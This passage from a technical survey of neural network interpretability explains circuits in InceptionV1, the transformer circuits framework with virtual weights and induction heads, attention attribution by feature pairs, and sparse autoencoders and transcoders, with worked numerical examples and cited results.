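The hand-written network is the strictest test of the weight-based account. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) built an artificial version of the curve detectors, using a small Python program to set the weights of hundreds of neurons over five layers. The first neurons detect simple oriented edges, and later ones combine these to detect short lines, then longer lines and simple curves, and finally full curves. At each stage the program places positive weights along the tangent of the target shape and repeats the pattern at other orientations. This short description covers most of the network's roughly 50,000 parameters.

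The artificial neurons respond to synthetic curves roughly as the trained ones do, across a range of radii and orientations. The resemblance is qualitative, and the artificial detectors handle variations in colour and texture less well. The experiment shows that the described method is sufficient to detect curves, but not that the trained network uses only this method. Olah and colleagues acknowledge that they don't understand the role of many smaller weights into the original detectors, and a hand-written copy that omits these weights doesn't show what they do.

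### Dog heads and cars

Deeper in InceptionV1, a circuit spanning four layers detects dog heads. Three of the layers contain two mirrored pathways, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right. Each pathway inhibits the other at every step, which sharpens the contrast between them. Neurons in the last layer respond to a head facing either way. Olah and colleagues call this pattern "unioning over cases".

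The weight grids show some of the geometry. A head detector excites a neuron for a head with a neck only on the correct side of the neck. In the final step, the excitatory regions for left-facing and right-facing heads extend from the centre in different directions, so the snouts of both can fall on the same point. The network could have reached similar invariance more crudely, by responding to eyes, fur and a snout in any arrangement. The circuit is an incomplete description, because parts of heads also influence the later detectors through more direct paths.

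Olah reports in the talk that when the researchers removed the detector for right-facing heads with necks, the network misclassified animals that faced right, which supports the reading.

Polysemantic neurons made such circuits hard to trace in the later layers. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) addresses this by using learned features instead of neurons. It describes separate features in mixed4b for animals facing left and right, both mainly in the layer's 5×5 convolution branch. These features are further evidence that the network distinguishes the two directions, although the paper doesn't test the mutual inhibition. In the last part of the circuit, a feature feeds one detector for dogs with fluffy white fur and two that seem to respond to dog legs.

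A related mechanism may exist in ResNet18, a classifier that adds the input of each block of layers to the block's output. Longon (2025), in *Naturally Computed Scale Invariance in the Residual Stream of ResNet18*, looked for channels where the input responds to a small version of a pattern and the block's own output responds to a larger one. Their sum would respond to both sizes. In each of two intermediate blocks, about 18 per cent of channels met the criteria.

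Longon then replaced these channels' activations with their averages. Relative to doing the same to random channels, this reduced accuracy slightly but consistently more on enlarged images than on normal ones. The criteria relied on responses to feature visualizations, and Longon calls the findings tentative. Unlike the dog-head circuit, this mechanism adds two cases together without any sign that they inhibit each other.

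The third circuit in Olah and colleagues' essay ends with a car neuron in mixed4c. It responds to windows at the top of its field of view and wheels at the bottom. In the next layer, the network spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs, and there is no equally clear car detector.

The network had a clean car neuron before it mixed the car feature with others, so it could separate cars from dogs and the mixing was avoidable. Olah and colleagues interpret this as superposition, which works here as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together.

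### The weights that diagrams leave out

All these diagrams show only selected connections. Voss and colleagues usually chose the largest weights and did not examine the long tail of small ones. They did not know how much the network's behaviour depended on the small weights, but suspected that polysemantic neurons might make them important.

A diagram of the car circuit that shows only windows, wheels and car bodies leaves out every other input to the car neuron. In *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022) asked what justifies this choice and how much of the neuron's behaviour is preserved. Their method removes kernels, the small grids of weights between pairs of channels, and measures the correlation between a neuron's original activations and its activations in the reduced network. A correlation of 1 means the pattern of responses is fully preserved,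 up to a change of scale.

One way to choose which kernels to keep is to rank them by the average size of their weights. Other methods use gradients to estimate how much each kernel contributes to the target neuron on a set of 2,000 images. In tests on 60 neurons from each of five networks, including InceptionV1, the gradient-based rankings preserved the neurons' behaviour better than ranking by weight size did. The largest weights are therefore a reasonable place to start, but not the best guide to which kernels matter to a neuron.

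Some neurons needed very few connections. For one neuron in AlexNet, an early image classifier, the method kept 13 of 12,864 preceding kernels, and the activations remained highly correlated with the originals. The resulting diagram suggested that the neuron mostly responds to a magenta dot to the right of centre, although its feature visualization looked far more complex. The behaviour of other neurons changed quickly as kernels were removed. Hamblin and colleagues examined 896 AlexNet neurons, and when they kept 20 per cent of the kernels or fewer, the results varied widely between neurons. The removed kernels seem to matter for some neurons but not others, so a short diagram needs to be tested in each case.

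They also used pruning to separate the meanings of a polysemantic neuron, which responded to terrier faces and to metal cylinders with horizontal lines. They extracted one set of kernels that preserved the response to terriers and another that preserved the response to metal. As they removed more kernels, each set lost the other response before its own. The two sets shared much of the first layer and then diverged. When the researchers divided the images at random, the two sets were nearly identical. In this neuron, at least, two different computations activate the same unit, and the edges can be sorted by which computation they contribute to.

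### Ten neurons or one curved feature

The curve detectors were the clearest case for treating neurons as features, but later work has complicated that case. The ten neurons leave gaps between their preferred orientations. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained sparse autoencoders on five early layers and found some curve features that closely match the known neurons and additional ones that fill several of the gaps.

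Gorton also examined a neuron that responds to curves in two very different orientations. The autoencoder split it mainly into two single-curve features and one double-curve feature. With stronger pressure towards sparsity, the double-curve feature weakened and the other two grew, which suggests that the double-curve feature was partly an artefact of the method. Gorton presents these results as examples, not a systematic survey, but they show that the original list of neurons left out some of the network's curve features. A circuit diagram drawn between those neurons therefore lacks some nodes.

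Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (*Structuring Sparsity*, 2026) go further and argue that both the neurons and the autoencoder features are slices of a single curved feature. Their method groups directions into blocks, so one feature can occupy several dimensions. In InceptionV1, one 16-dimensional block stayed active for curves of every orientation. As the researchers rotated a synthetic curve through 360 degrees, the block's contribution to the activations traced a closed loop.

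They split the loop into periodic components called Fourier modes. The first repeats every 360 degrees and accounts for 59 per cent of the variation. The second repeats every 180 degrees and accounts for 18 per cent, and the third repeats every 120 degrees and accounts for 12 per cent.

The second mode may solve an older puzzle about why many curve detectors in the layers before mixed3b also respond weakly to curves facing the opposite way. Suppose a neuron's input is 0.5 cos θ + cos 2θ, where θ is the angle between the curve and the neuron's preferred orientation. The input is 1.5 at 0 degrees, −1 at 90 degrees and 0.5 at 180 degrees. After ReLU, the neuron responds strongly at its preferred orientation and more weakly at the opposite one. In this example, the weaker response comes entirely from the cos 2θ term, which repeats every 180 degrees.

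The curved feature would also help explain the signs in the curve circuit. If two detectors correspond to points on a circle, the dot product of their directions is proportional to the cosine of the angle between them, which is positive for similar orientations and negative for opposite ones. The weights Olah and colleagues found follow this pattern. But Fel and colleagues' evidence comes from activations, and their method looks for multidimensional features by design. Their result shows that one block can describe the whole family compactly. It doesn't make the edges between individual detectors wrong, but it suggests they are samples of a smoother relationship. An edge between two blocks would be a matrix instead of a single number.

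### Evidence from other vision networks

Olah and colleagues had only anecdotal evidence that the same circuits form in different networks. The most detailed comparison from the Circuits thread is of high-low frequency detectors, which Schubert and colleagues found as individual neurons in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50, all between 29 and 33 per cent of the way through the network. In each network, the detectors together covered all orientations.

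One-sided NMF of the weights also produced a clear high-frequency factor and a clear low-frequency factor in AlexNet, InceptionV3 and ResNetV2-50, again with nearly opposite spatial patterns. In InceptionV1, the bottleneck before mixed3a might have helped produce such clean factors, because it already compresses the inputs into a few channels. It cannot be the whole explanation, because the other networks have no such bottleneck at that point. These results come close to the evidence needed to establish universality, but they cover only one family of neurons across two adjacent layers.

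All these networks are convolutional. Vision transformers instead divide an image into patches and exchange information between them through attention. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) describes sparse autoencoders trained on every layer of three vision transformers, with 6,600 features labelled by hand. Features in the early layers include curve detectors that each respond to a particular angle and together cover the full range.

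The study traced the inputs to one feature for upper-half curves. Colour-contrast features feed a line detector, line detectors feed a simple curve detector, and lines and simple curves feed the more complex upper-half curve feature. InceptionV1 builds its curves in the same order, but this comparison is based on only one worked example. The edges in this circuit are also gradient-based attributions averaged over all the patches of an image. They show which features contributed but not where in the image those features had to be, so they can't confirm that the transformer has the arrangement of tangent curves seen in InceptionV1's weights.

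Broader surveys cover many more models but provide less information about connections. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) decomposed the representations of 162 vision models into interpretable dimensions. It measured how consistently each dimension reappeared across models and found that many did. In controlled comparisons, none of architecture, training objective or training data alone explained which dimensions were shared. Dimensions that recurred across models also tended to align better with biological vision.

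Olah and colleagues suggested that features first discovered in artificial networks might later be found in brains, with high-low frequency detectors as a possible example. The Bernstein Network, an organisation for computational neuroscience, describes newly discovered visual neurons whose receptive fields have two parts, each specialised for a different spatial frequency. These neurons only partly resemble the detectors in InceptionV1, which respond to a change in frequency from one side to the other. In the neurons, one part of the receptive field responds to textures and the other responds only to precisely arranged patterns.

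## Connections through a transformer's residual stream and attention

Most language models are transformers, in which very few weights connect one neuron directly to another. Nearly all signals pass through a vector that every layer shares, called the residual stream, and attention carries them between words by amounts that depend on the text. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) showed how to calculate connections across such a model from its weights. It mainly covers one-layer and two-layer models with attention but no MLP layers, the part of a transformer that contains ordinary neurons.

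### From tokens to logits

A language model splits its text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, here of about 50,000. The embedding matrix *E* turns each token into a vector, which starts the residual stream at that position. Each layer reads from the stream by multiplying it by a matrix, then adds its output back to the stream. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix *U* turns the stream at each position into logits, one for every token that might come next.

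MLP layers and attention layers usually alternate. An MLP layer processes each position separately. It multiplies the stream by an input matrix *W*ᵢₙ, applies a nonlinear function to each neuron, and multiplies the result by an output matrix *W*ₒᵤₜ. An attention layer contains several heads that run in parallel and move information between positions. At each position, a head divides its attention among that position and all earlier ones, in shares that add up to 1, and brings in information from each in proportion to its share.

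### Virtual weights

Suppose the neurons of an early MLP layer have the activations *a*. The layer adds *W*ₒᵤₜ*a* to the residual stream. Because layers only ever add to the stream, a later layer receives this vector plus *x*, the sum of everything else written so far. Multiplying by the later layer's input matrix gives

*W*ᵢₙ(*W*ₒᵤₜ*a* + *x*) = (*W*ᵢₙ*W*ₒᵤₜ)*a* + *W*ᵢₙ*x*

The matrix *W*ᵢₙ*W*ₒᵤₜ holds the virtual weights between an earlier layer and a later one, however far apart they are. Each entry is the dot product of an earlier neuron's write direction and a later neuron's read direction. If the first neuron writes along (1, 0.5, 0) and the second reads along (2, −2, 3), their virtual weight is 2 − 1 + 0 = 1.

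The expanded weights of InceptionV1 were approximate because they ignored the ReLUs between layers. The residual stream has no such nonlinearity, so apart from normalization, a virtual weight exactly describes the direct path. Layers in between can still change what the later neuron reads. In the example, a neuron in one of those layers that reads along (1, 0.5, 0) and writes in the opposite direction could erase the signal first. Elhage and colleagues found neurons and heads with roughly this structure, and suggested that they free up space in the stream.

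Space in the residual stream is limited. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons that have written to the stream outnumber its dimensions 100 to 1. Like word embeddings, the stream has no privileged basis, so its individual dimensions have no special meaning. Researchers can use virtual weights to study what passes through the stream without interpreting those dimensions.

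### Expanding a one-layer model into paths

A model with no layers would compute its logits as *UE* times the current token. Each entry of this matrix is how much the current token raises or lowers the logit of a possible next token. Since the logits depend only on the current token, the model can at best learn which tokens tend to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

Adding an attention head brings in four more matrices. At each earlier position *j*, the value matrix *V* selects information from the stream, and the output matrix *O* determines what the head writes. Let *t*ⱼ be a list with a 1 for the token at position *j* and zeros elsewhere, and let *A*ᵢⱼ be the share of attention that position *i* gives to position *j*. The logits at position *i* are

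*U*(*Et*ᵢ + Σⱼ *A*ᵢⱼ*OVEt*ⱼ) = *UEt*ᵢ + Σⱼ *A*ᵢⱼ(*UOVE*)*t*ⱼ

The right-hand side separates the model into paths from input to output. With more heads, the sum has more terms of the second kind.

The query matrix *Q* and the key matrix *K* determine the attention. The head gives each pair of positions a score, the dot product of *QEt*ᵢ and *KEt*ⱼ, which equals *t*ᵢᵀ(*E*ᵀ*Q*ᵀ*KE*)*t*ⱼ. A function called softmax then turns the scores into shares: it raises the number *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total. This leaves three matrices to read:

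| Part of the model | Matrix | What one entry describes |
|---|---|---|
| Direct path | *UE* | Effect of the present token on a next token's logit |
| OV circuit | *UOVE* | Effect of an attended token on a next token's logit |
| QK circuit | *E*ᵀ*Q*ᵀ*KE* | Attention score between the present token and an earlier one |

"Circuit" here means a product of matrices rather than a set of features with edges between them. Every row and column corresponds to a token, so the meaning of both ends of a connection is already known. The drawback is that each matrix has about 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues compare understanding the one-layer model to understanding a giant linear regression. They know what every number does, but there are too many numbers to keep in mind.

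### A skip-trigram in the weights

An attention head in a one-layer model connects an earlier source token, the current token, and a possible next token. Elhage and colleagues call this pattern a skip-trigram. In "keep … in mind", for example, a head attends from "in" back to "keep" and raises the logit of "mind".

Suppose an attention head's QK entry for "in" attending to "keep" is 3, all other scores are 0, and its OV entry from "keep" to "mind" is 2. In the text "keep it in", softmax exponentiates the three scores for "in" to give *e*³ ≈ 20.1, 1 and 1, so "keep" receives 20.1 ÷ 22.1 ≈ 0.91 of the attention. The head therefore adds 0.91 × 2 ≈ 1.8 to the logit of "mind".

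If the same head also handles "keep … at bay", it needs a QK entry of 3 for "at" and "keep" and an OV entry of 2 from "keep" to "bay". The contributions from "keep" are then:

| Text so far | Attention to "keep" | Added to "mind" | Added to "bay" |
|---|---|---|---|
| keep it in | 0.91 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| keep it at | 0.91 | 1.8 | 1.8 |

The head now also promotes "keep it in bay" and "keep it at mind". This is unavoidable because the QK entry depends only on the source and present tokens, the OV entry depends only on the source and next tokens, and no weight in the head depends on all three. The direct path could lower the logit of "bay" after "in", but it would do so after every "in", whether or not "keep" came before.

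Elhage and colleagues call these wrong completions bugs and often found them in their models. Researchers can find such a bug in the weights even if nobody has seen the model make the mistake.

Most heads in the one-layer models mainly copied, meaning that they raised the logit of the token they attended to. One way to detect copying is to calculate the eigenvalues of the OV circuit. A positive eigenvalue means that some combination of tokens raises the logits of that same combination. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in one model were copying heads. The measure is imperfect. For example, the matrix with rows (4, 3) and (−2, −1) has positive eigenvalues, 1 and 2, but the second token lowers its own logit by 1.

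### Two heads that form an induction head

In a model with two attention layers, an earlier head's output can affect a later head's queries, keys or values, which Elhage and colleagues call Q-, K- and V-composition. In the small two-layer models they studied, the main use of composition was to form induction heads, which continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text.

Suppose a text contains the name Dursley, split into the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley", and has just reached "D" for the second time. The model can predict "urs" in three steps:

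1. In the first layer, a head at "urs" attends to the previous token, "D". It adds *O*₁*V*₁*E* times "D" to the stream at "urs", which records the token that came before.
2. In the second layer, the induction head at the new "D" compares its query with the keys of earlier positions. The record at "urs" contributes to the score through the matrix *E*ᵀ*Q*₂ᵀ*K*₂*O*₁*V*₁*E*. If this matrix has large positive entries on its diagonal, the score is high wherever the preceding token was also "D".
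3. The induction head's OV circuit, *UO*₂*V*₂*E*, also has large positive entries on its diagonal. It copies the attended token, so the logit of "urs" rises.

An induction head can use the same weights for any repeated token. It attends to the token that followed the current one last time, whereas a copying head in a one-layer model can only use which tokens plausibly follow the current one.

In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Olah restates this mechanism as connections between features. For a feature X, the first head has weights from X to a feature for "the previous token was X". The induction head's QK circuit matches X in the query with that feature in the key, and its OV circuit has weights from X to a "say X" feature. This description also applies to features more abstract than single tokens.

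The weights of the two-layer model fit this account. All its induction heads had strongly positive eigenvalues for both the composed matrix in step 2 and the OV circuit in step 3. Elhage and colleagues also tested the heads on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, where ordinary word statistics don't help, and the heads still attended to the right positions.

A software bug caused an error in their diagram of composition in this model. The original showed significant composition with only one first-layer head, which attended to the previous token. The corrected diagram showed that two of the induction heads also rely on a head that attends to the last several tokens. The three-step mechanism is therefore the simplest way to build an induction head, but it doesn't fully describe every induction head.

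### Why attention is harder to read than ordinary layers

Unlike an ordinary edge, an OV weight is scaled by attention, so it has no effect when the attention is zero. Holding attention fixed at the values recorded from a run of the model makes the logits of an attention-only model a linear function of the tokens. Attribution graphs also hold attention fixed, but this leaves out why the model attended where it did.

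Attention scores come from pairs of query and key features, so the number of weights grows with the square of the number of features. With 10 million features, the size of one dictionary that Anthropic's researchers use, a single head has 10¹⁴ pairs.

Softmax also makes the effect of a QK weight depend on the rest of the text. In the skip-trigram example, a score of 3 gave "keep" 91 per cent of the attention because there were only two other tokens, both scoring 0. With 100 others scoring 0, its share would be 20.1 ÷ 120.1, or about 17 per cent, and it would add only 0.33 to the logit of "mind". Adding 10 to every score for a given query would not change how its attention is distributed. A larger QK weight for one query token therefore does not necessarily mean more attention than a smaller weight for another.

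The equations also leave out word order. Many models use rotary position embeddings, which rotate queries and keys according to their positions, so the attention score between two features changes with the distance between their tokens.

The path expansion gives the weights into an MLP neuron, *W*ᵢₙ*E* from the present token and *W*ᵢₙ*OVE* from the tokens a head attends to. These weights resemble a weight grid in InceptionV1, with heads in place of relative positions. But the expansion can't continue through the neuron's nonlinearity, so researchers have to interpret the neuron before they can go further. Elhage and colleagues had little success interpreting MLP neurons, and MLP layers hold about two-thirds of a standard transformer's parameters.

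### Normalization

Before each layer reads from the residual stream, a transformer usually normalizes it. Layer normalization, which the models of Elhage and colleagues use, subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and offset to each entry. Everything except the division is a fixed linear operation plus a constant, so one can fold it into the neighbouring weights.

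The division depends on everything else in the stream. If other features double the standard deviation, a virtual weight of 1 behaves like a weight of 0.5. All sources that a layer reads at one position share the same divisor, so their relative contributions stay correct. Paths through different layers have different divisors, so they are hard to compare from weights alone. Attention adds a further difficulty because keys at different positions also have different divisors.

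Methods that explain a single input can avoid the problem by using the divisor from that input. *DifFRACT* (2026), which traces circuits in diffusion models, recalculates the mean but holds the divisor and the attention fixed. The resulting connections are linear, but they no longer describe what the model does on every input. In the first layer, the problem has an exact solution, because one can normalize each token's embedding in advance.

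### Explaining attention by pairs of features

In larger models, attention heads read features that earlier layers have built up, and tables of tokens no longer explain their scores. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, use features from sparse autoencoders instead. They write the residual stream at the query position as a sum of write directions *d*ᵢ with strengths *a*ᵢ, and the stream at the key position as a sum of directions *d*ⱼ with strengths *b*ⱼ. Multiplying out the score gives

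Σᵢⱼ *a*ᵢ*b*ⱼ(*d*ᵢᵀ*Q*ᵀ*Kd*ⱼ)

plus terms for biases and for whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. The expression in brackets is a fixed weight between two features. Each complete term is an attribution, which is zero unless both features are active. If the strengths are 2 and 3 and the weight is 0.5, the pair adds 3 to the score.

Kamath and colleagues applied this to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a production model from Anthropic. In one example, the model was asked whether a banana is yellow. Pairing "banana" and "yellow" features raised the attention scores of one set of heads and lowered those of another. With "red" in place of "yellow", these effects reversed. The first set of heads led to features for plausible statements, and the second to features for discordant ones. Strengthening one "red" feature and weakening one "yellow" feature in the queries of these heads was enough to change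 the model's answer from yes to no.

The same heads helped check whether 18 + 5 = 23. The researchers found no clear evidence in either case that the model first worked out the right answer and then compared it with the one given. An explanation that treated attention as fixed would have missed the mechanism, because mostly the same "banana" features contributed to both outcomes and the difference was in which heads carried them.

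One can also screen feature pairs for rules that hold across prompts. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* describes a 2025 method that selects a head's 100 most salient key features and the 100 best query features for each, which leaves 10,000 pairs to examine. In the first layer, where the features are tokens, the method produces skip-trigrams such as "Vancouver … speaks → English".

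In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) analyze attention heads without using a dictionary of features. They choose a property in advance and compare how a head's queries and keys vary together when the property matches and when it does not. The difference identifies the directions through which the property affects the attention score. They tested the method on two open models, Llama 3.1-8B Instruct and Qwen 3-4B Instruct.

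In Llama, categories such as fruits and animals needed one dimension each. Heads that retrieved facts of the form "the jam is in box Z" used two or three dimensions for the items' order and nine or ten for their identity. Exchanging both components between two boxes moved most of the attention from one to the other, while random directions had a negligible effect. For the categories, exchanging the components moved only part of the attention, so other features must also contribute. The method can find only properties that researchers think to look for.

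*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) takes its candidate directions from the weights. It extends a method from *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (Franco and Crovella, 2025). The singular value decomposition rewrites a head's matrix *Q*ᵀ*K* as a sum of terms, each with one query direction, one key direction and a strength. A "signal" is what one earlier component, such as a head or an MLP layer, writes along one of these directions. The method removes the most influential signals one by one until the head stops attending to the chosen token. It calculates the effect of each removal after softmax, so it accounts for competition between tokens for attention.

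On the task that Makelov and colleagues used, where the model must name the recipient of a gift, this reduced the average circuit in GPT-2 Small from 639 edges under the earlier method to 154. In Google's Gemma-2 2B, the number fell from 7,086 to 215. A language model then described the signals, and a statistical test checked whether the descriptions fitted the strongest examples better than random ones. By this test, 63 per cent of signals were interpretable in GPT-2 Small, 50 per cent in Pythia-160M and 31 per cent in Gemma-2 2B. Passing the test shows that a signal is consistent, but its description may still be incomplete.

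The circuits in GPT-2 Small depended on whether the recipient's name came first or second. The same head moved the name to the output in both cases, but it received very different signals. When the name came second, four earlier heads marked it as the second item in a pair. When it came first, the head relied on more general cues about sentence structure. A diagram of only which heads were connected would have left out this difference. Franco and colleagues do not trace what caused an MLP layer to write a signal, so their circuits are incomplete too.

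### When a head is the wrong unit

A single head can do several unrelated things. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath et al., 2026) describes a head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that earlier work had linked to measuring the width of a line of text. The head also connects the parts of long words and the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776". The feature pairs for individual years suggested that it handles every year from 1000 to 1999. When the researchers tested all of these years in a fixed prompt, however, the head attended strongly only up to 1986, a limit that attributions on a handful of examples had not revealed.

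The weights of another head produced a clearer rule. For each country, the head's query pointed away from the keys of the country's own cities, with an average cosine similarity of −0.47, and was almost at right angles to the keys of cities elsewhere. Countries and their cities had slightly similar directions in the residual stream, so the QK weights had reversed the relationship. This predicts that a country's name should attend more to foreign cities than to its own. In 98 per cent of 185 test sentences that listed four of a country's cities and one foreign city, the country's name attended most to the foreign city. However, the rule explained only part of the head's behaviour on ordinary text.

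One behaviour can also involve many heads. When a prompt mentions Aunt Sally and later ends with "Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally", partly because a feature for the names of aunts and uncles attracts attention to the earlier name. To stop the prediction, Kamath and colleagues had to remove this feature from the keys of roughly 3 to 10 per cent of the model's heads. When they held the other heads' attention fixed, removing it from fewer than half as many heads was enough, which suggests that later heads normally compensate. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) reports that one behaviour in GPT-2 involved more than forty heads before training for sparse attention and five afterwards.

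Attention heads can compensate for each other, so a small weight in one head is ambiguous. The head may have no weight for a useful connection because another head already provides it.

Attention features may also be in superposition across heads, but this is less certain. In *Progress on Attention* (April 2025), Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues reported preliminary experiments on an 18-layer model. They trained networks to imitate an attention layer, and each feature in these networks could use a mixture of heads. When they restricted each feature to one head, the networks needed two to four times as many active features for the same accuracy, and the features were harder to interpret. This is indirect evidence, because a more restricted network would probably do somewhat worse even without superposition. A year later, Luger and colleagues still had no confirmed example of superposition across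 heads in a real language model.

The number of dimensions may be a more basic obstacle. Jermyn and colleagues tried to reproduce attention patterns with pairs of features in which each query feature interacts with just one key feature. They could not match the original attention well with a reasonable number of active pairs, and about a thousand induction features accounted for nearly all of the attention they did reproduce. They suspected that some attention can't be reduced to single pairs. Luger and colleagues suggest that the head that selects answers to multiple-choice questions may be an example. This head also matches relevant content in dialogue and sentiment classification, using different features each time. They think it may perform one general operation that needs many dimensions, in which case a list of its largest weights would show many instances of the operation but not the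 general rule.

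## Weights between features found by sparse dictionaries

Polysemantic neurons stopped Elhage and colleagues from extending their path expansion through the MLP layers of a language model. Since about 2023, researchers have dealt with such neurons by training a second, much wider network on the model's activations. This network supplies a dictionary of features, each with its own read and write directions, and researchers calculate weights between those features instead of between neurons.

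### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder turns a layer's activation vector *x* into a long list of feature strengths *a*, then rebuilds the vector from that list. In the form that Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024) give in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, the two steps are

*a* = ReLU(*Rx* + *b*)

*x̂* = *Da*

The rows of the encoder matrix *R* are the features' read directions, and the columns of the decoder matrix *D* are their write directions. Training adjusts *R*, *D* and *b* to make the following loss as small as possible over many inputs:

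‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ(*a*₁ + *a*₂ + …)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on the total strength of the active features, and λ sets the balance between the two.

A small example shows why the penalty helps find features in superposition. Suppose a layer of two neurons stores three features along (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), and only the second is active, at strength 2, so the activations are (−1, 1.73). A dictionary of the three true directions can rebuild this vector with one feature at strength 2, for a penalty of 2λ. A dictionary aligned with the neuron axes needs a strength of 1 along (−1, 0) and 1.73 along (0, 1), for a penalty of 2.73λ. Both reconstructions are exact, so the true directions give the lower total loss. The write directions must have a fixed length, because otherwise training could shrink the penalty by making the strengths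 small and the write vectors long. Like superposition itself, the method also relies on features rarely being active together.

### The layer between two autoencoders

A researcher can train one autoencoder on an MLP layer's input and another on its output, but no fixed weight connects their features. The signal passes through the MLP's neurons, each of which applies a nonlinearity, and a typical feature is a combination of very many neurons.

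Suppose an input feature with strength *s* affects an output feature through a single neuron, ReLU(2*s* + *x* − 3), where *x* is everything else the neuron receives. When *s* = 1 and *x* = 0, the sum inside the ReLU is −1, so a small change in *s* has no effect. When *s* = 1 and *x* = 2, the sum is 1, and the output changes twice as fast as *s*. The effective weight between the two features is therefore 0 on the first input and 2 on the second.

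Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) point out in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that an experiment on one input cannot show how two features are connected in general.

### Transcoders

A transcoder avoids the problem by replacing the MLP layer instead of describing its input or output. It has the same equations as an autoencoder, apart from an extra bias *c* in Dunefsky and colleagues' version, but a different target:

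*a* = ReLU(*Rx* + *b*)

*ŷ* = *Da* + *c*

Here *x* is the input to the MLP layer, and the loss is ‖MLP(*x*) − *ŷ*‖² + λ(*a*₁ + *a*₂ + …). Training with this loss produces a wider MLP layer whose neurons are the features, with few of them active at a time.

A transcoder has a ReLU too, but it acts on one feature at a time, after the feature has added up its inputs. Nothing nonlinear lies on the direct path from one feature's output to the next feature's input, apart from normalization. If feature *i* in an earlier transcoder has the write direction *d*ᵢ, and feature *j* in a later one has the read direction *r*ⱼ, the earlier feature contributes

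*a*ᵢ × (*d*ᵢ · *r*ⱼ)

to the later one at the same token. The strength *a*ᵢ depends on the input. The product *d*ᵢ · *r*ⱼ is a virtual weight, and it is the same for every input. Ge and colleagues, who used the same construction, call this property edge invariance. If a source with a large positive edge becomes active in a new context, one can expect the target to become active again unless other features now inhibit it.

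A contribution through an attention head separates in the same way. If a token gives an earlier token the attention share *A*, the contribution is *a*ᵢ × *A* × (*r*ⱼ · *OVd*ᵢ), and only the last factor is fixed. Ge and colleagues studied a feature in GPT-2 Small that is active inside square brackets. In text such as "[1 1 1 [2] 3]", a feature for opening brackets supplies 103 per cent of that feature's activation at "2" and 314 per cent at "3". The second figure is so high because a feature for closing brackets pushes the activation back down. On average, 84 per cent of the contribution passes through one head.

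Dunefsky and colleagues also calculate a "de-embedding" for each feature, *E*ᵀ*r*ⱼ, which lists how strongly each token in the vocabulary directly excites it. For one feature in the first layer of GPT-2 Small, the top entries were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which suggests that the feature responds to surnames, mainly Polish ones.

### Early results and skip transcoders

Dunefsky and colleagues trained transcoders on three models that were small by 2024 standards: GPT-2 Small, with about 120 million parameters, and versions of Pythia with 410 million and 1.4 billion. They compared the transcoders with autoencoders trained on the same MLP layers. At equal sparsity, replacing the layer with a transcoder harmed the model's predictions no more than replacing the layer's output with an autoencoder's reconstruction, and often less. The comparison may have favoured transcoders,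 because the researchers tuned the learning rate for transcoders and used the same rate for autoencoders.

They also judged 50 random transcoder features and 50 random autoencoder features from the 410-million-parameter model without knowing which were which. They could interpret 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the autoencoder features.

In nine further tests, the researchers tried to work out what a feature does without seeing any text that activates it. For one feature, they started from a token they could not see, on which the feature was strongly active. Tracing the edges back from that token led to features whose de-embeddings were semicolons. Edges from earlier tokens led to features for years such as 1973, for an opening bracket, and for surnames. They guessed that the feature responds to semicolons in academic citations. When they looked at the text, the top examples included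 "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)".

The other main example was a known circuit in GPT-2 Small. After "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", the correct continuation is a number greater than 37. In the MLP layer most responsible, transcoder features respond to years in a certain range and raise the logits of the years that follow. A handful of features recovered most of the model's performance, and matching that took many more neurons. Adding the 24th-ranked feature made the result sharply worse because it raised the logits of all years about equally. Even the full transcoder did not perform as well as the original layer.

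Later work changed the design. In *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) point out that a transcoder with 32 active features can apply only a linear map of rank 32 or less to its input. An MLP layer does not have this limit. Their skip transcoder therefore adds a learned matrix that connects the input directly to the output:

*ŷ* = *D* TopK(*Rx* + *b*) + *Sx* + *c*

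TopK keeps the *k* strongest features and sets the rest to zero, so the loss needs no sparsity penalty. The skip matrix *S* is linear, so it adds only a fixed term to the weights between features before and after the layer.

The results below are for 32 active features. Detection is how accurately a language model could pick out the texts that activate a feature when given a description of that feature. The loss increase is how much worse the original model predicts text with the substitute in place.

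| Model | Detection, autoencoder | Detection, skip transcoder | Loss increase, autoencoder | Loss increase, skip transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 70.2% | 80.9% | 1.10% | 0.73% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 71.7% | 79.4% | 1.50% | 1.00% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 75.8% | 79.6% | 1.60% | 0.53% |

The features of a plain transcoder on Pythia-160M were more interpretable than the autoencoder's, with a detection score of 78.7 per cent, but the transcoder increased the loss more, by 1.23 per cent. Dunefsky and colleagues' finding that transcoders involve no loss of accuracy therefore did not hold in every setting.

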